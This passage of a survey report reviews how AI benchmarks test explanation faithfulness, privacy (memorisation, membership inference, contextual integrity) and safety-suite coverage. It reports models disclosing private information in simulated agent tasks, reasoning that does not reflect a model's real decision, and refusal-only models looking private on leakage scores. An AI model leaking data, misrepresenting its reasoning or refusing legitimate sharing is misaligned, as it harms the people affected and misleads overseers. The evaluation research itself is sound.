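*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that disagreement is only informative if the methods are meant to calculate the same quantity. Some methods measure how much a tiny change to a feature would change the output, while others measure how much of the output the feature accounts for, compared with a baseline. If an applicant's income is far above the bank's threshold, it may account for the whole approval even though a small pay cut would change nothing. The two kinds of method would then give income very different scores, and both scores could be correct.

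This reply explains some of the disagreement, but it doesn't help the bank choose a method. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting attributions, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Testing the attributions for faithfulness may not show which of them are true of the model. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three existing criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these criteria are sufficiency, which is whether the features named in the explanation are enough to produce the output, and comprehensiveness, which is whether the output changes without them.

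Suppose a different loan model refuses anyone with a low income or a past default, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only income passes the sufficiency test, because low income alone leads to refusal. But it fails the comprehensiveness test, because the model would still refuse the applicant for the default. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the general idea of faithfulness does not settle choices such as which test to use, and that testers have to justify them by the explanation's purpose. Here, an applicant who wants to know what to fix needs an explanation that names both income and the default.

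### Why the results don't compare

The tests can reach different verdicts on the same model. The postcode model from the start of this section would probably do as follows:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hint about a manager's opinion | No score | The model ignores the hint, so its decision never switches |
| Cut the paragraph about income | Unfaithful | The decision stays the same |
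| Predict decisions for ordinary applicants | Useful | Income and postcode usually point the same way |
| Predict decisions when only the postcode changes | Misleading | The explanation gives no reason to expect a change |

Similar conflicts occur in real models. Zaman and Srivastava took the explanations that had failed their hint test and applied another test, which makes a model unlearn the knowledge in one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the three models, at least half of the explanations they could test this way passed.

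Even tests that all alter a model's reasoning don't reliably improve together. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained three models to do better on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether other measures improved. Among four tests that alter the reasoning, a gain on one came with a gain on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. A gain on one test can come with a loss on another because a model should keep its answer when someone rewords its reasoning but change it when someone adds a mistake. A model that ignored its reasoning would pass the first test and fail the second. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) therefore recommends treating the measures as a family rather than as interchangeable.

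Trends with model size can also differ between studies. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks, while Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more useful with size in the Qwen 3 family. Both results can be true, because a larger model may depend less on its written reasoning and still describe its criteria better.

Better statistics can't settle which test is right, because there is no agreed record of a model's true reasons to check the tests against. The usual reply is that planted hints do provide a ground truth, at least for the case being tested. If the model answers C with the hint and B without it, the hint made a difference, whatever else affected the answer.

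Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, extended this idea to test the measures themselves. They altered the facts stored in models so that one version would treat Berlin as the capital of France and another would treat London as the capital. Both versions should answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is true of one should be false of the other. A good measure should score the true explanation higher for each version. All seven measures they tested often did no better than chance.

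The reply is correct but limited. This experiment shows that a local ground truth can expose bad measures, but a good result on planted cues may not carry over to a model's ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, cite a method that gained 35 percentage points in a test with hints but only 2 points on more general questions. They also tried three tools for reading a model's internal activity. All three had helped investigators find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but none helped predict how changes to a prompt would affect naturally occurring behaviour.

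Their own approach is to look for natural mistakes and experiment on them. Gemma 3 27B, for example, misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This is good evidence that the original names misled the model, though nobody had planted them to do so. It doesn't show that the names were the only cause. The researchers don't treat their written explanations as ground truth, and they score predictions only against the measured effects of changes like this one.

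Stanford HAI reported in 2026 that the standardised data needed to track explainability over time does not exist. A higher score from a different test, or from the same test with new hints or a new judge, therefore isn't good evidence that explanations have become more faithful. Young recommends that researchers publish the range of results from several scorers, along with the exact instructions for any judge model. Readers could then see whether the difference between two models is larger than the difference between two scoring methods.

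## Privacy: several different properties tested under one name

Privacy tests often measure different properties, whereas explainability tests measure roughly the same property in different ways. One privacy test might check whether a model recites someone's phone number from its training data, while another checks whether an assistant forwards a confidential email to the wrong colleague. A developer could report either result as a privacy score.

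Five properties commonly go by the name:

| Property | What the tester supplies | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of memorised text | The start of a passage from the training data | The model continues with the original text |
| Membership inference | Passages from inside and outside the training data | The tester can use the model to tell them apart |
| Leakage from the conversation | Personal details, a task and often a rule against revealing them | The response reveals the details |
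| Inference of personal traits | Text that doesn't state the trait | The model works out the trait |
| Contextual integrity | A situation in which someone could share information | The information reaches someone who shouldn't have it |

Extraction and membership inference concern the training data. The other three concern information a model receives during use, so they would matter even if the training data contained nothing personal.

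Early test suites mixed these properties. DecodingTrust, a 2023 suite for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested whether email addresses could be extracted from the models, using the Enron corpus, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails. It also tested whether the models repeated personal details from earlier in a conversation, and whether they kept secrets that the prompt marked with words such as "in confidence". TrustLLM, from 2024, also used the Enron emails, and added tests of whether models agreed with people about when sharing information is acceptable and whether they refused requests for private details. In both suites, a model could look more private by refusing more often, even if it had memorised just as much. Harm benchmarks often include a privacy category, but they agree poorly on it.

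### Extracting memorised text

A tester checks for extraction by giving the model the first part of a passage from its training data and comparing the model's continuation with the rest. For example, if the training data includes an email that says "You can reach Maria Keller at home on" followed by a phone number, the tester enters the words before the number. The model fails if it produces the right digits.

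The score is usually the share of passages that the model completes correctly. A score of 2% means that the model completed 2 of every 100 passages tested, not that it has memorised 2% of its training data. The same model could score higher if the tester used longer openings or more widely copied passages.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, point out that extraction requires a long enough opening and a way to check that the output is genuine. An attacker who doesn't have Maria Keller's email can't easily tell her real number from one the model made up.

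Comparing a model's output with the original text can also mislead. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)*, Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma (2026) criticise tests of memorised data for relying on exact or overlapping wording. A model that wrote "New York City" where the original had "Brooklyn" could pass while still revealing roughly where someone lived. By contrast, a model that recites a software licence has memorised text without exposing anyone's private information.

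### Membership inference and the disputed results

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can harm someone even if the model never repeats the record. For example, if a clinic trained a model only on records of patients with HIV, anyone who learned that a person's record was in the data would also learn that the person had HIV.

The tester collects members, which are passages from the training data, and non-members, which are not. The simplest attack relies on the fact that training makes a model better at predicting the text it was trained on. It calculates the model's loss, or average surprise, on each passage:

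loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(fragment k | all earlier fragments)

Here n is the number of word fragments in the passage, and p is the probability the model gave the fragment that came next. The attack classifies passages with a low loss as members. Some text, such as a list that repeats the same phrase, is easy for any model to predict, so other attacks correct for this. One divides the loss by the passage's compressed size, and another subtracts a second model's loss.

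The usual score is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the attack ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1, so a lower score suggests better privacy.

Some early results that looked alarming came from benchmarks whose members (texts in the model's training data) and non-members also differed in date. Researchers had chosen the members from before the model's training cut-off and the non-members from after it. An attack reached an AUC of 0.74 on one of these benchmarks, WikiMIA, which uses Wikipedia passages, and 0.88 on another, BookMIA, which uses books.

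In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered by using a classifier that counted words and had no access to the model. It reached 0.99 on WikiMIA and 0.94 on BookMIA, outperforming the attacks that used the model. The most useful words on WikiMIA were years, such as 2014 and 2023. On BookMIA they included fragments such as "didn" and "wasn", because contractions were formatted differently in the two groups.

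Matching the dates didn't solve this. Another dataset used books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, with similar publication dates between 1850 and 1910 in both groups. But the library had changed the standard text in its files, so the two groups still looked different. Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of each book, but word counts still gave an AUC of 0.89.

Duan and colleagues tested the effect of dates directly. They attacked the Pythia models, whose training data is public, using random held-out passages as non-members. No attack exceeded an AUC of 0.6 on any type of text except computer code from GitHub. They then replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards. The best AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model had memorised as much as before. This shows that a difference in dates can produce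 a high score, but Duan and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original experiments, so they couldn't prove that dates explain all of the earlier results.

Random held-out passages have a different problem, which is that they often share text with the training data. In Duan and colleagues' Wikipedia non-members, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences also appeared in the training data. A tester can remove the passages with the most overlap, but the rest may be unusual. Meeus and colleagues found that word counts alone gave an AUC of 0.86 on GitHub code after strict filtering of this kind.

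Two benchmarks try to avoid both problems. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses copies of a model that its developer saved partway through training. Data the model had already seen are the members, and data later in the training queue are the non-members. The developer had shuffled the queue, so the groups shouldn't differ in any other way. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) instead matches members and non-members on wording and, where possible, date and quality.

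| Test set | Non-members | Best AUC using the model | AUC from word counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Later Wikipedia text | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| BookMIA | Later books | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Duan and colleagues, Wikipedia | Random held-out articles | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues | Data later in the training queue | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Shi and colleagues | Passages matched to the members | 0.68 | 0.50 |

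None of Wang and colleagues' attacks on Pythia models did significantly better than chance. Shi and colleagues' higher figure partly reflects the type of text. Their compression-based attack had an average AUC of 0.59 on data from the first stage of training and 0.78 on data from the middle stage, where curated mathematics problems were especially easy to detect. When they deliberately mismatched the groups, AUCs shifted by up to 0.42.

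These attacks take little compute, and an attacker with more resources could do more. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters. Their attack compares the target model's loss on a passage with the losses of 128 reference models, only some of which trained on that passage. It beat chance, but its AUC stayed just below 0.7 when the models trained once on a realistic amount of data. Repetition made the data easier to detect. When they trained one model twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to run this attack, so it might have worked on the models they tested.

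Even a perfect membership test would measure only whether an exact passage was in the training data. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single word fragment in passages from the training data, their membership tests classified almost all of the altered passages as not in the data, although these passages still contained nearly all the information in the originals.

Membership inference also can't replace an extraction test. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could identify a passage as training data and how easily they could extract it.

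### Personal details in the conversation

Assistants often receive personal details that they need for some purposes but shouldn't repeat for others. Fujita and colleagues test whether models obey an explicit rule about revealing such details. Each of their 16,105 test items contains a profile of an invented person and a task, and most also limit how precisely the response may reveal one attribute (location, age, race or ethnicity, or occupation).

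If a profile says that someone comes from San Francisco, the rule might allow the response to mention the country but nothing more precise. "Based in the United States" would then pass, but "from California" would fail. A judge model identifies what the response reveals, and a fixed hierarchy of places determines whether that is too precise. The violation rate is the share of responses that are more precise than the rule allows, counting only items where a violation is possible.

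The 11 models in the study had an average violation rate of 10.0% with GPT-4o as the judge and 13.7% with Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-4o classified 62% of the violations as revealing more than the rule allowed but less than the exact detail. A simple search for the exact detail missed over 80% of violations. For instance, one model did not name a special-education teacher's occupation, which the rule prohibited, but wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs".

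The two judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5, assigned the same level of detail to 82.7% of the 223,872 responses they labelled, but their disagreements changed the models' ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the third-lowest violation rate when GPT-4o was the judge (8.8%) and the second-highest when Claude Sonnet 5 was (16.0%). Llama-3.1-70B had the lowest rate according to GPT-4o, and GPT-5 had the lowest according to Claude Sonnet 5.

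As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human label for level of detail on 86.7% and 82.1% of 400 responses, respectively. But on 289 responses that could have broken a rule, their F1 scores for detecting actual violations were only 57.1 and 61.5. F1 falls with both missed violations and false alarms, and a perfect judge would score 100. Fujita and colleagues estimate that correcting the judges' errors would change the reported rates by at most one percentage point, so many of the errors probably cancel out. The benchmark is therefore better evidence about averages than about any single response or a small gap between models.

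The choice of tasks affects the violation rate more than the choice of model does. Under a complete ban on revealing someone's occupation, the rate was 0.2% when the task was to recommend productivity habits and 68.7% when it was to describe the person's professional background. A tester could therefore get a low or a high score for the same model by changing the mix of tasks. The second task also conflicts with the ban, since it is hard to describe a career without hinting at the job.

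A response can obey the rule and still mention something irrelevant, which Fujita and colleagues score separately as unnecessary exposure. When a task didn't require the attribute, GPT-4o classified 26% of responses as revealing something about it anyway, and Claude Sonnet 5 classified 31% that way. Unnecessary exposure was especially common in hiring recommendations, where GPT-4o classified 36% of responses as revealing a candidate's age, race or ethnicity without needing to.

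### Inferring traits from ordinary text

A model can also reveal personal information that it was never given. Suppose someone writes in an online forum that their school wheeled a television into the hall for the first Moon landing. A reader can work out that this person is now over 60, even though they haven't given their age. Fujita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Staab and colleagues showing that language models can infer personal attributes from public text in this way.

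To test whether a model can infer personal traits from text, a researcher gives it writing by people whose traits are known, leaves out any direct statement of those traits, and asks the model to guess them. Each correct guess counts as a privacy failure, so higher accuracy is a worse result. Accuracy means little without a baseline. If 70% of the writers were American, a model that always guessed "American" would be right 70% of the time without using the text.

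This test differs from the others because the model doesn't need to have memorised anything about the person, and the user supplied the text willingly. Removing personal records from the training data would do little to prevent such guesses. A model that refused to guess would score lower, but it might still be able to guess, and might do so if the request were phrased differently.

The same guess can count as a failure in one test and not in another. A model that correctly inferred someone's ethnicity from their surname would fail a trait-inference test, but Fujita and colleagues generally exclude such guesses from their violation rate. They count only what follows from the facts in a response, not what is merely typical.

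### Contextual integrity: who may tell whom

None of these tests fully accounts for who receives the information. The recipient is central to contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting, so the same fact can be fine to tell one person and wrong to tell another. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026) describes each act of sharing with five parameters.

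Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to handle its correspondence. A patient's employer asks when she will return to work. The assistant looks up her record and replies that she is being treated for severe depression and should be back on 4 May.

| Parameter | In the hospital |
|---|---|
| Sender | The hospital's assistant |
| Recipient | The patient's employer |
| Subject | The patient |
| Information type | Her diagnosis |
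| Transmission rule | The employer may know when she will return, but may learn the diagnosis only if she agrees |

Suppose an assistant with access to a hospital's records tells an employer about a patient's illness. The assistant would pass an extraction test, because it has memorised none of the records. Membership inference would do no better than chance, because the patient's record was never in the training data. The assistant didn't infer her illness either, since the record states it. A test with explicit rules would catch the mistake only if it included a rule about diagnoses. But the assistant would fail a test of contextual integrity, because it gave the employer information the employer had no right to receive.

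A single parameter can determine whether a disclosure is appropriate. The assistant could properly send the same diagnosis to a psychiatrist who was about to treat the patient, or to the employer if she had asked the hospital to explain her absence. A filter that removed every diagnosis from outgoing messages would prevent the original mistake but make the referral to the psychiatrist useless.

The employer's request is a hard case because part of it is legitimate. Ebead and colleagues separate a real need for information from the right to receive it. They illustrate the difference with requests for an online shopper's home address:

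| Who asks, and when | Does the situation call for an address? | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Another shopper, while comparing laptops | No | Withhold |
| A courier company's employee, in the same discussion | No | Withhold |
| The shop's marketing team, after a purchase | Yes | Withhold |
| The shop's delivery team, after a purchase | Yes | Share |

They then simulated conversations in which one model held private information and another tried to obtain it. In the standard set-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash always withheld information in cases like the first row and always shared it in cases like the last. It disclosed information more often in cases like the marketing team's than in those like the courier employee's. A real need for the information seems to make a request from the wrong person more persuasive.

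Private information can also be about more than one person. Medical records often mention relatives, and group photos show several people. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on situations like these. Six recognised that the information belonged to several people more than 90% of the time, but seven scored below 74% at identifying the others.

### Knowing the norm and following it

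The easiest way to test contextual integrity is to describe a situation and ask a model whether sharing the information would be appropriate. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, also tests what models do. It starts from 493 short descriptions of an inappropriate disclosure and expands each into a story, then into a record of an assistant using tools such as email. The model being tested writes the final message. The main findings, according to Hussain and colleagues, were that models' answers to privacy questions didn't reliably predict their actions, and that leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions.

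*MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) found a similar gap with images. Each of its 1,026 pairs of cases places one photo in a situation where sharing it is appropriate and another where it isn't. When GPT-4o was asked to judge an assistant's planned action, its precision and recall imply that it recognised about 90% of the inappropriate cases. When it had to complete the tasks itself, it leaked sensitive visual information in 90.4% of them and sensitive text in 43.7%. Testing only its judgement would have made the model look much safer than it was when acting.

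*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants in simulated workplaces. In each of 125 scenarios, an assistant has to send a message to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague or someone outside the company. It searches emails, chats and meeting notes, which normally contain four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't see. The prompt doesn't label which are which.

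A judge model then calculates three scores. The leakage rate is the share of sensitive items that the assistant disclosed. The violation rate is the share of scenarios in which it disclosed at least one. Conveyance is the share of necessary items that it passed on.

| Model | Leakage | Violation | Conveyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.08% | 15.80% | 53.08% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.37% | 21.33% | 76.92% |
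| GPT-4o | 8.79% | 21.33% | 87.35% |
| GPT-5 | 11.21% | 27.83% | 93.04% |
| Grok-3 | 26.66% | 50.87% | 94.97% |

These are five of the nine models in the study, including those with the lowest and highest violation rates. Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates. Pressure from users also increased violations. GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled when a user listed sources for the assistant to consult without first checking them for sensitive material.

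The violation rate depends heavily on how many sensitive items a scenario contains. If a model had a 10% chance of disclosing each item, independently of the others, it would disclose at least one in 34% of scenarios with four items and in 72% of scenarios with twelve. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5's violation rate went up as they raised the number of items, while its leakage rate went down.

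Leakage rates aren't comparable between benchmarks either. In Sharma, Hussain and colleagues' *Loose Lips* (2026), two models with personal profiles talk to each other to complete a task, such as negotiating with a landlord. Qwen3 4B Instruct, which did best at the tasks, disclosed an average of about 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with Grok-3's 26.66% in the workplace test. But the profiles contain an average of 147 facts each, so 4.7% could mean several disclosures in one conversation, while Fu and colleagues count a leak of one item in four as 25%.

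People also don't fully agree on what counts as a leak. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) showed people pairs of messages written by AI assistants, using only pairs in which three judge models all agreed that at least one message leaked something. Two people judging the same message agreed 78.4% of the time on whether it leaked something. This gives a kappa of 0.558, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge can check a response against an explicit rule, but contextual integrity depends on norms that people may dispute, and a better judge model can't settle those disputes.

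### When refusing everything looks private

A useless model that never answers would get a perfect score on most of the tests described so far if they measured only leakage. The hospital assistant, for example, could protect every patient's privacy by refusing to write to anyone, including the doctors who need the records.

Some benchmarks reward a model for always judging that sharing is inappropriate. Every situation that Hussain and colleagues constructed involves inappropriate sharing, so when they ask whether the sharing is appropriate, the right answer is always no. A model that answered no without reading the situation would score 100%. Wang and Zhang make the same criticism of several earlier benchmarks, including PrivacyLens.

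Privacy benchmarks need cases in which the model should share information, because otherwise a model that always withheld it would score perfectly. Such a model would get 100% on three of Ebead and colleagues' four types of request and zero on the fourth, where sharing is appropriate. An equally weighted average would still be 75%, so the score for appropriate sharing should be reported separately. Similarly, in Wang and Zhang's pairs, a model that refused to share any photo would leak nothing but would fail every case in which the recipient should have received the photo.

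Fu and colleagues' conveyance score shows differences between models that a measure of leakage alone would miss. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models, but it passed on only about half of the information recipients needed. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had the same violation rate, but GPT-4o conveyed about 10 percentage points more of the needed information.

Models that conveyed more also tended to leak more, though the correlation was moderate (0.40). Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed only 0.8% of the facts it should have withheld, but it also shared only 24.5% of the facts the task required, compared with 45.6% for Qwen3 4B Instruct.

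Privacy instructions can shift a model along this trade-off. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, its violation rate fell from 27.83% to 21.31%, but conveyance fell from 93.04% to 81.01%. Telling it to consider the roles of the sender and recipient gave a similar violation rate (22.13%) and kept conveyance somewhat higher, at 84.90%.

Usefulness doesn't always have to fall. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) inserted sensitive facts, such as homelessness or suicidal thoughts, into patients' case histories and asked medical questions that those facts would help to answer. They graded usefulness from 0 to 5 against a list of points a good answer should cover.

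| Version of the medical model Med42-v2-8B | Leakage | Usefulness (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 72.8% | 3.87 |
| Random changes to its choice of words | 20.5% | 3.03 |
| Further training on good example answers | 38.9% | 4.25 |

Random changes gave the lowest leakage but made the answers worse. Further training reduced leakage by nearly half and improved the answers, probably in part because the examples taught the model to answer this kind of question. The benchmark's leakage score is limited, however, because its judge compares each answer with the inserted facts without accounting for who will read it. An answer that told a treating doctor about a patient's suicidal thoughts would count as a leak.

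## What the large test suites include and leave out

Of seven well-known test suites, none tests transparency, explainability and privacy together, and two test none of them. These gaps come largely from the sources the suites' creators used for their categories. Suites based on a company's rules for its users test whether a model refuses requests, while those based on a law on developers' duties also test what people are told.

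### Where the categories come from

Academic researchers built DecodingTrust and TrustLLM to test properties they considered part of trustworthiness, such as robustness, fairness and privacy. TrustLLM also lists transparency and accountability as principles but doesn't test models on either.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, aims to give the public comparable results. It uses five existing benchmarks to cover six categories of risk taken from developers' acceptable-use policies: violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Up-to-date results already existed for only 17 of the 120 possible pairings of its 24 models and five benchmarks, and HELM Safety supplied the rest.

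AIR-Bench 2024 has much finer categories. There are 314, drawn from government regulations and company policies, with 5,694 prompts in total, or about 18 per category.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, developed AILuminate through an open working group that chose the hazards by consensus. The suite covers 12 hazards, including violent crime, privacy, defamation and specialised advice, such as health or legal advice (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILuminate*, 2025). It is meant for companies that build models or put them into products, and for policymakers and standards bodies. Many of these users aren't experts in testing, so AILuminate gives each system one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, and breaks the result down by hazard.

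GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, designed its *Responsible AI Bench* for local use. The suite, last run in August 2026, puts 50 hostile prompts to each model in four settings. In one setting, a chatbot that writes job descriptions has to handle criteria that would violate Singapore's guidelines on fair employment. The suite also tests whether models indicate that an answer is missing from a set of government documents, and whether they write different testimonials for students who differ only in the gender or ethnicity their names suggest.

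COMPL-AI is unusual in taking its categories from the European Union's AI Act. The Act imposes duties on the companies that provide AI systems, so a suite based on it has to address transparency and explainability in some way. A company's usage policy can forbid customers to use a chatbot to stalk someone, but the company has no reason to add a requirement that it publish its training data or explain its model's decisions.

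The table shows what each suite tests under the three headings. A blank means that it has no test there.

| Suite | Transparency | Explainability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust | | | Extraction of email addresses; repeating personal details and secrets from a conversation |
| TrustLLM | | | Extraction of email addresses; agreement with people about sharing; refusing requests for private details |
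| HELM Safety | | | |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | | | Refusing requests to violate someone's privacy |
| COMPL-AI (2024) | General ability; calibration; denying being human; watermarks | | Completing a named person's email address |
| AILuminate | | | Responses to prompts meant to elicit privacy violations |
| Responsible AI Bench | | | |

Under privacy, AIR-Bench and AILuminate test how a model responds to a user with bad intentions, while COMPL-AI tests what the model has memorised.

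Suites can also put similar tests under different headings, so comparing them by heading alone would miss the connection. COMPL-AI tests whether a model can recognise its own wrong answers and counts this towards interpretability. GovTech puts its test of admitting ignorance under robustness, and Stanford HAI's framework puts volunteering uncertainty honestly under factuality and truthfulness.

### How COMPL-AI turns a law into tests

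In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six ethical principles in the EU AI Act. For each principle, they gathered the relevant duties from the Act's articles, restated them as technical requirements for a language model, and looked for benchmarks that could measure those requirements. They put every result on a scale from 0 to 1 and took simple averages, because the Act doesn't rank the requirements. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

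For the principle of transparency, the steps led to these tests:

| Duty in the Act | COMPL-AI's test | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Inform deployers of a system's capabilities and limitations | General-ability tests, such as MMLU and the programming test HumanEval | 0.48–0.91 |
| Let deployers interpret the output ("interpretability") | Two calibration tests | 0.61–0.98 |
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI | 74 questions on which the model must deny being human | 0.36–1.00 |
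| Mark generated text so that software can detect it ("traceability") | Detection of a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the text | 0 for every model |
| Give information relevant to explaining the output ("explainability") | None | |

The third and fourth tests fit the word "transparency" fairly well, because both concern whether people can find out that they are dealing with a machine or reading its output.

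COMPL-AI's general-ability tests are a poor measure of transparency. The EU AI Act requires companies to report what their models can and can't do, but COMPL-AI gives a higher transparency score to a model that can do more. A company that published its model's score of 0.40 on a programming test would be more transparent than one that hid a score of 0.90, yet the first company's model would do worse on this part of COMPL-AI.

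Averages can also mislead when a score is missing. Claude 3 Opus did at least as well as Llama 3 70B on every transparency requirement for which both had a score, but its average was 0.64, compared with Llama's 0.65. Guldimann and colleagues had no calibration result for Claude, so its zero for watermarking counted for a third of its average, while Llama's zero counted for a quarter.

COMPL-AI's transparency score also leaves out most of what the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures. Four companies had results on both in 2024. Meta ranked first of the four on the Index and OpenAI last, but OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had the highest COMPL-AI transparency score of all 12 models (0.71), while Meta's best model scored 0.65. In their discussion, Guldimann and colleagues concluded that no popular model complied even with the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed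 so little about training and training data. This finding did not affect the transparency scores.

### Calibration in place of interpretability

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. In one of COMPL-AI's two tests, the model answers a trivia question and then assesses whether its answer was correct. In the other, it has to identify a film from a row of emoji, and the tester reads the probabilities that the model gives to the possible titles. Both tests use the expected calibration error:

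ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The tester sorts the N answers into groups with similar confidence. For each group b of n_b answers, the tester takes the difference between the share that were right and the average confidence, and weights it by the size of the group. If a model was 80% confident in each of 100 answers but got only 60 right, its error would be 0.20. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0.

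Calibration shows a deployer when to check an answer, but not how the model reached it. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 100 loan applicants an 80% chance of repaying, and 80 of them repay. The model is perfectly calibrated even if it used only their postcodes, and a loan officer couldn't tell that from the score. A model that guesses at random among four options and gives each a 25% chance is also calibrated, because it will be right about a quarter of the time.

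Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration covers only part of interpretability. They chose it because methods for examining a large model's internal workings didn't scale well enough for realistic use. They found no rigorous way to measure how well a model's outputs can be explained, so they left the explainability requirement without a test. That seems better than relabelling another measurement, because readers can see that explainability hasn't been measured.

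The Act's duties on interpretability and explainability apply only to high-risk systems, such as some used in education or critical infrastructure, but COMPL-AI assesses every model against the combined requirements for all types of system. This is reasonable because a business can build a general-purpose model into a high-risk product. However, a low score on interpretability doesn't mean that an ordinary chatbot violates the law, and Guldimann and colleagues say that their results have no legal force.

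The second version of *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, is still in progress. Its current list includes harder general-ability tests but still uses the same two kinds of calibration test for interpretability. The developers warn against comparing scores between versions, even on the same benchmark, because they now run several tests differently. The law has also changed since the original COMPL-AI paper, which interprets the 2024 text of the EU AI Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that a regulation amending the Act became applicable on 27 July 2026.

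### The same models on two suites

Stanford HAI found that most models released in 2024 and 2025 had average scores between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety. HAI suggests that the suite may now be too coarse to show meaningful differences between leading models. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected the separate scores behind these averages from an October 2025 release, along with AIR-Bench scores from the same date.

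| Model | HELM Safety average | HarmBench, one of its five tests | AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The averages fall in a narrow range because all six models scored at least 0.92 on four of the five tests. Their scores on the fifth, HarmBench, ranged from 0.40 to 0.98, and that test accounts for about 80% of the gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. High scores on SimpleSafetyTests, one of the other four, aren't surprising, because Kaiyom and colleagues included its 100 prompts as a minimum standard that covers only obviously harmful requests.

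The two suites rank these six models in the same order, so a difference in scope doesn't always change a ranking. It did change the size of the gaps between scores. Grok 4 scored 0.14 below GPT-5 on HELM Safety and 0.53 below it on AIR-Bench. A buyer who saw only the HELM Safety scores might think the choice between the two models matters little.

Models can also rank differently in AIR-Bench's four broad categories than they do on its average. GPT-5 had a higher overall score than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Claude did better on content safety (0.88 compared with 0.83). GPT-5's lead came from system and operational risks, where it scored 0.98 and Claude scored 0.81. A company that mainly wanted to prevent harmful content would therefore have a reason to prefer Claude, despite its lower average.

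High scores remain a problem in a later release of HELM Safety, version 1.17.0. Three entries in a catalogue of benchmark data, Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *XSTest*, use results from that release for 81 models and list the tests as saturated. For HarmBench, "saturated" probably means that the best models have little room to improve, since weaker models had plenty in October 2025.

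### AILuminate grades under attack

AILuminate's ordinary test sends a system one prompt and grades one response. Ghosh and colleagues note that this leaves out hazards that emerge over a longer conversation. The test also provides little information about jailbreaking, which means deliberately trying to get round a system's safeguards.

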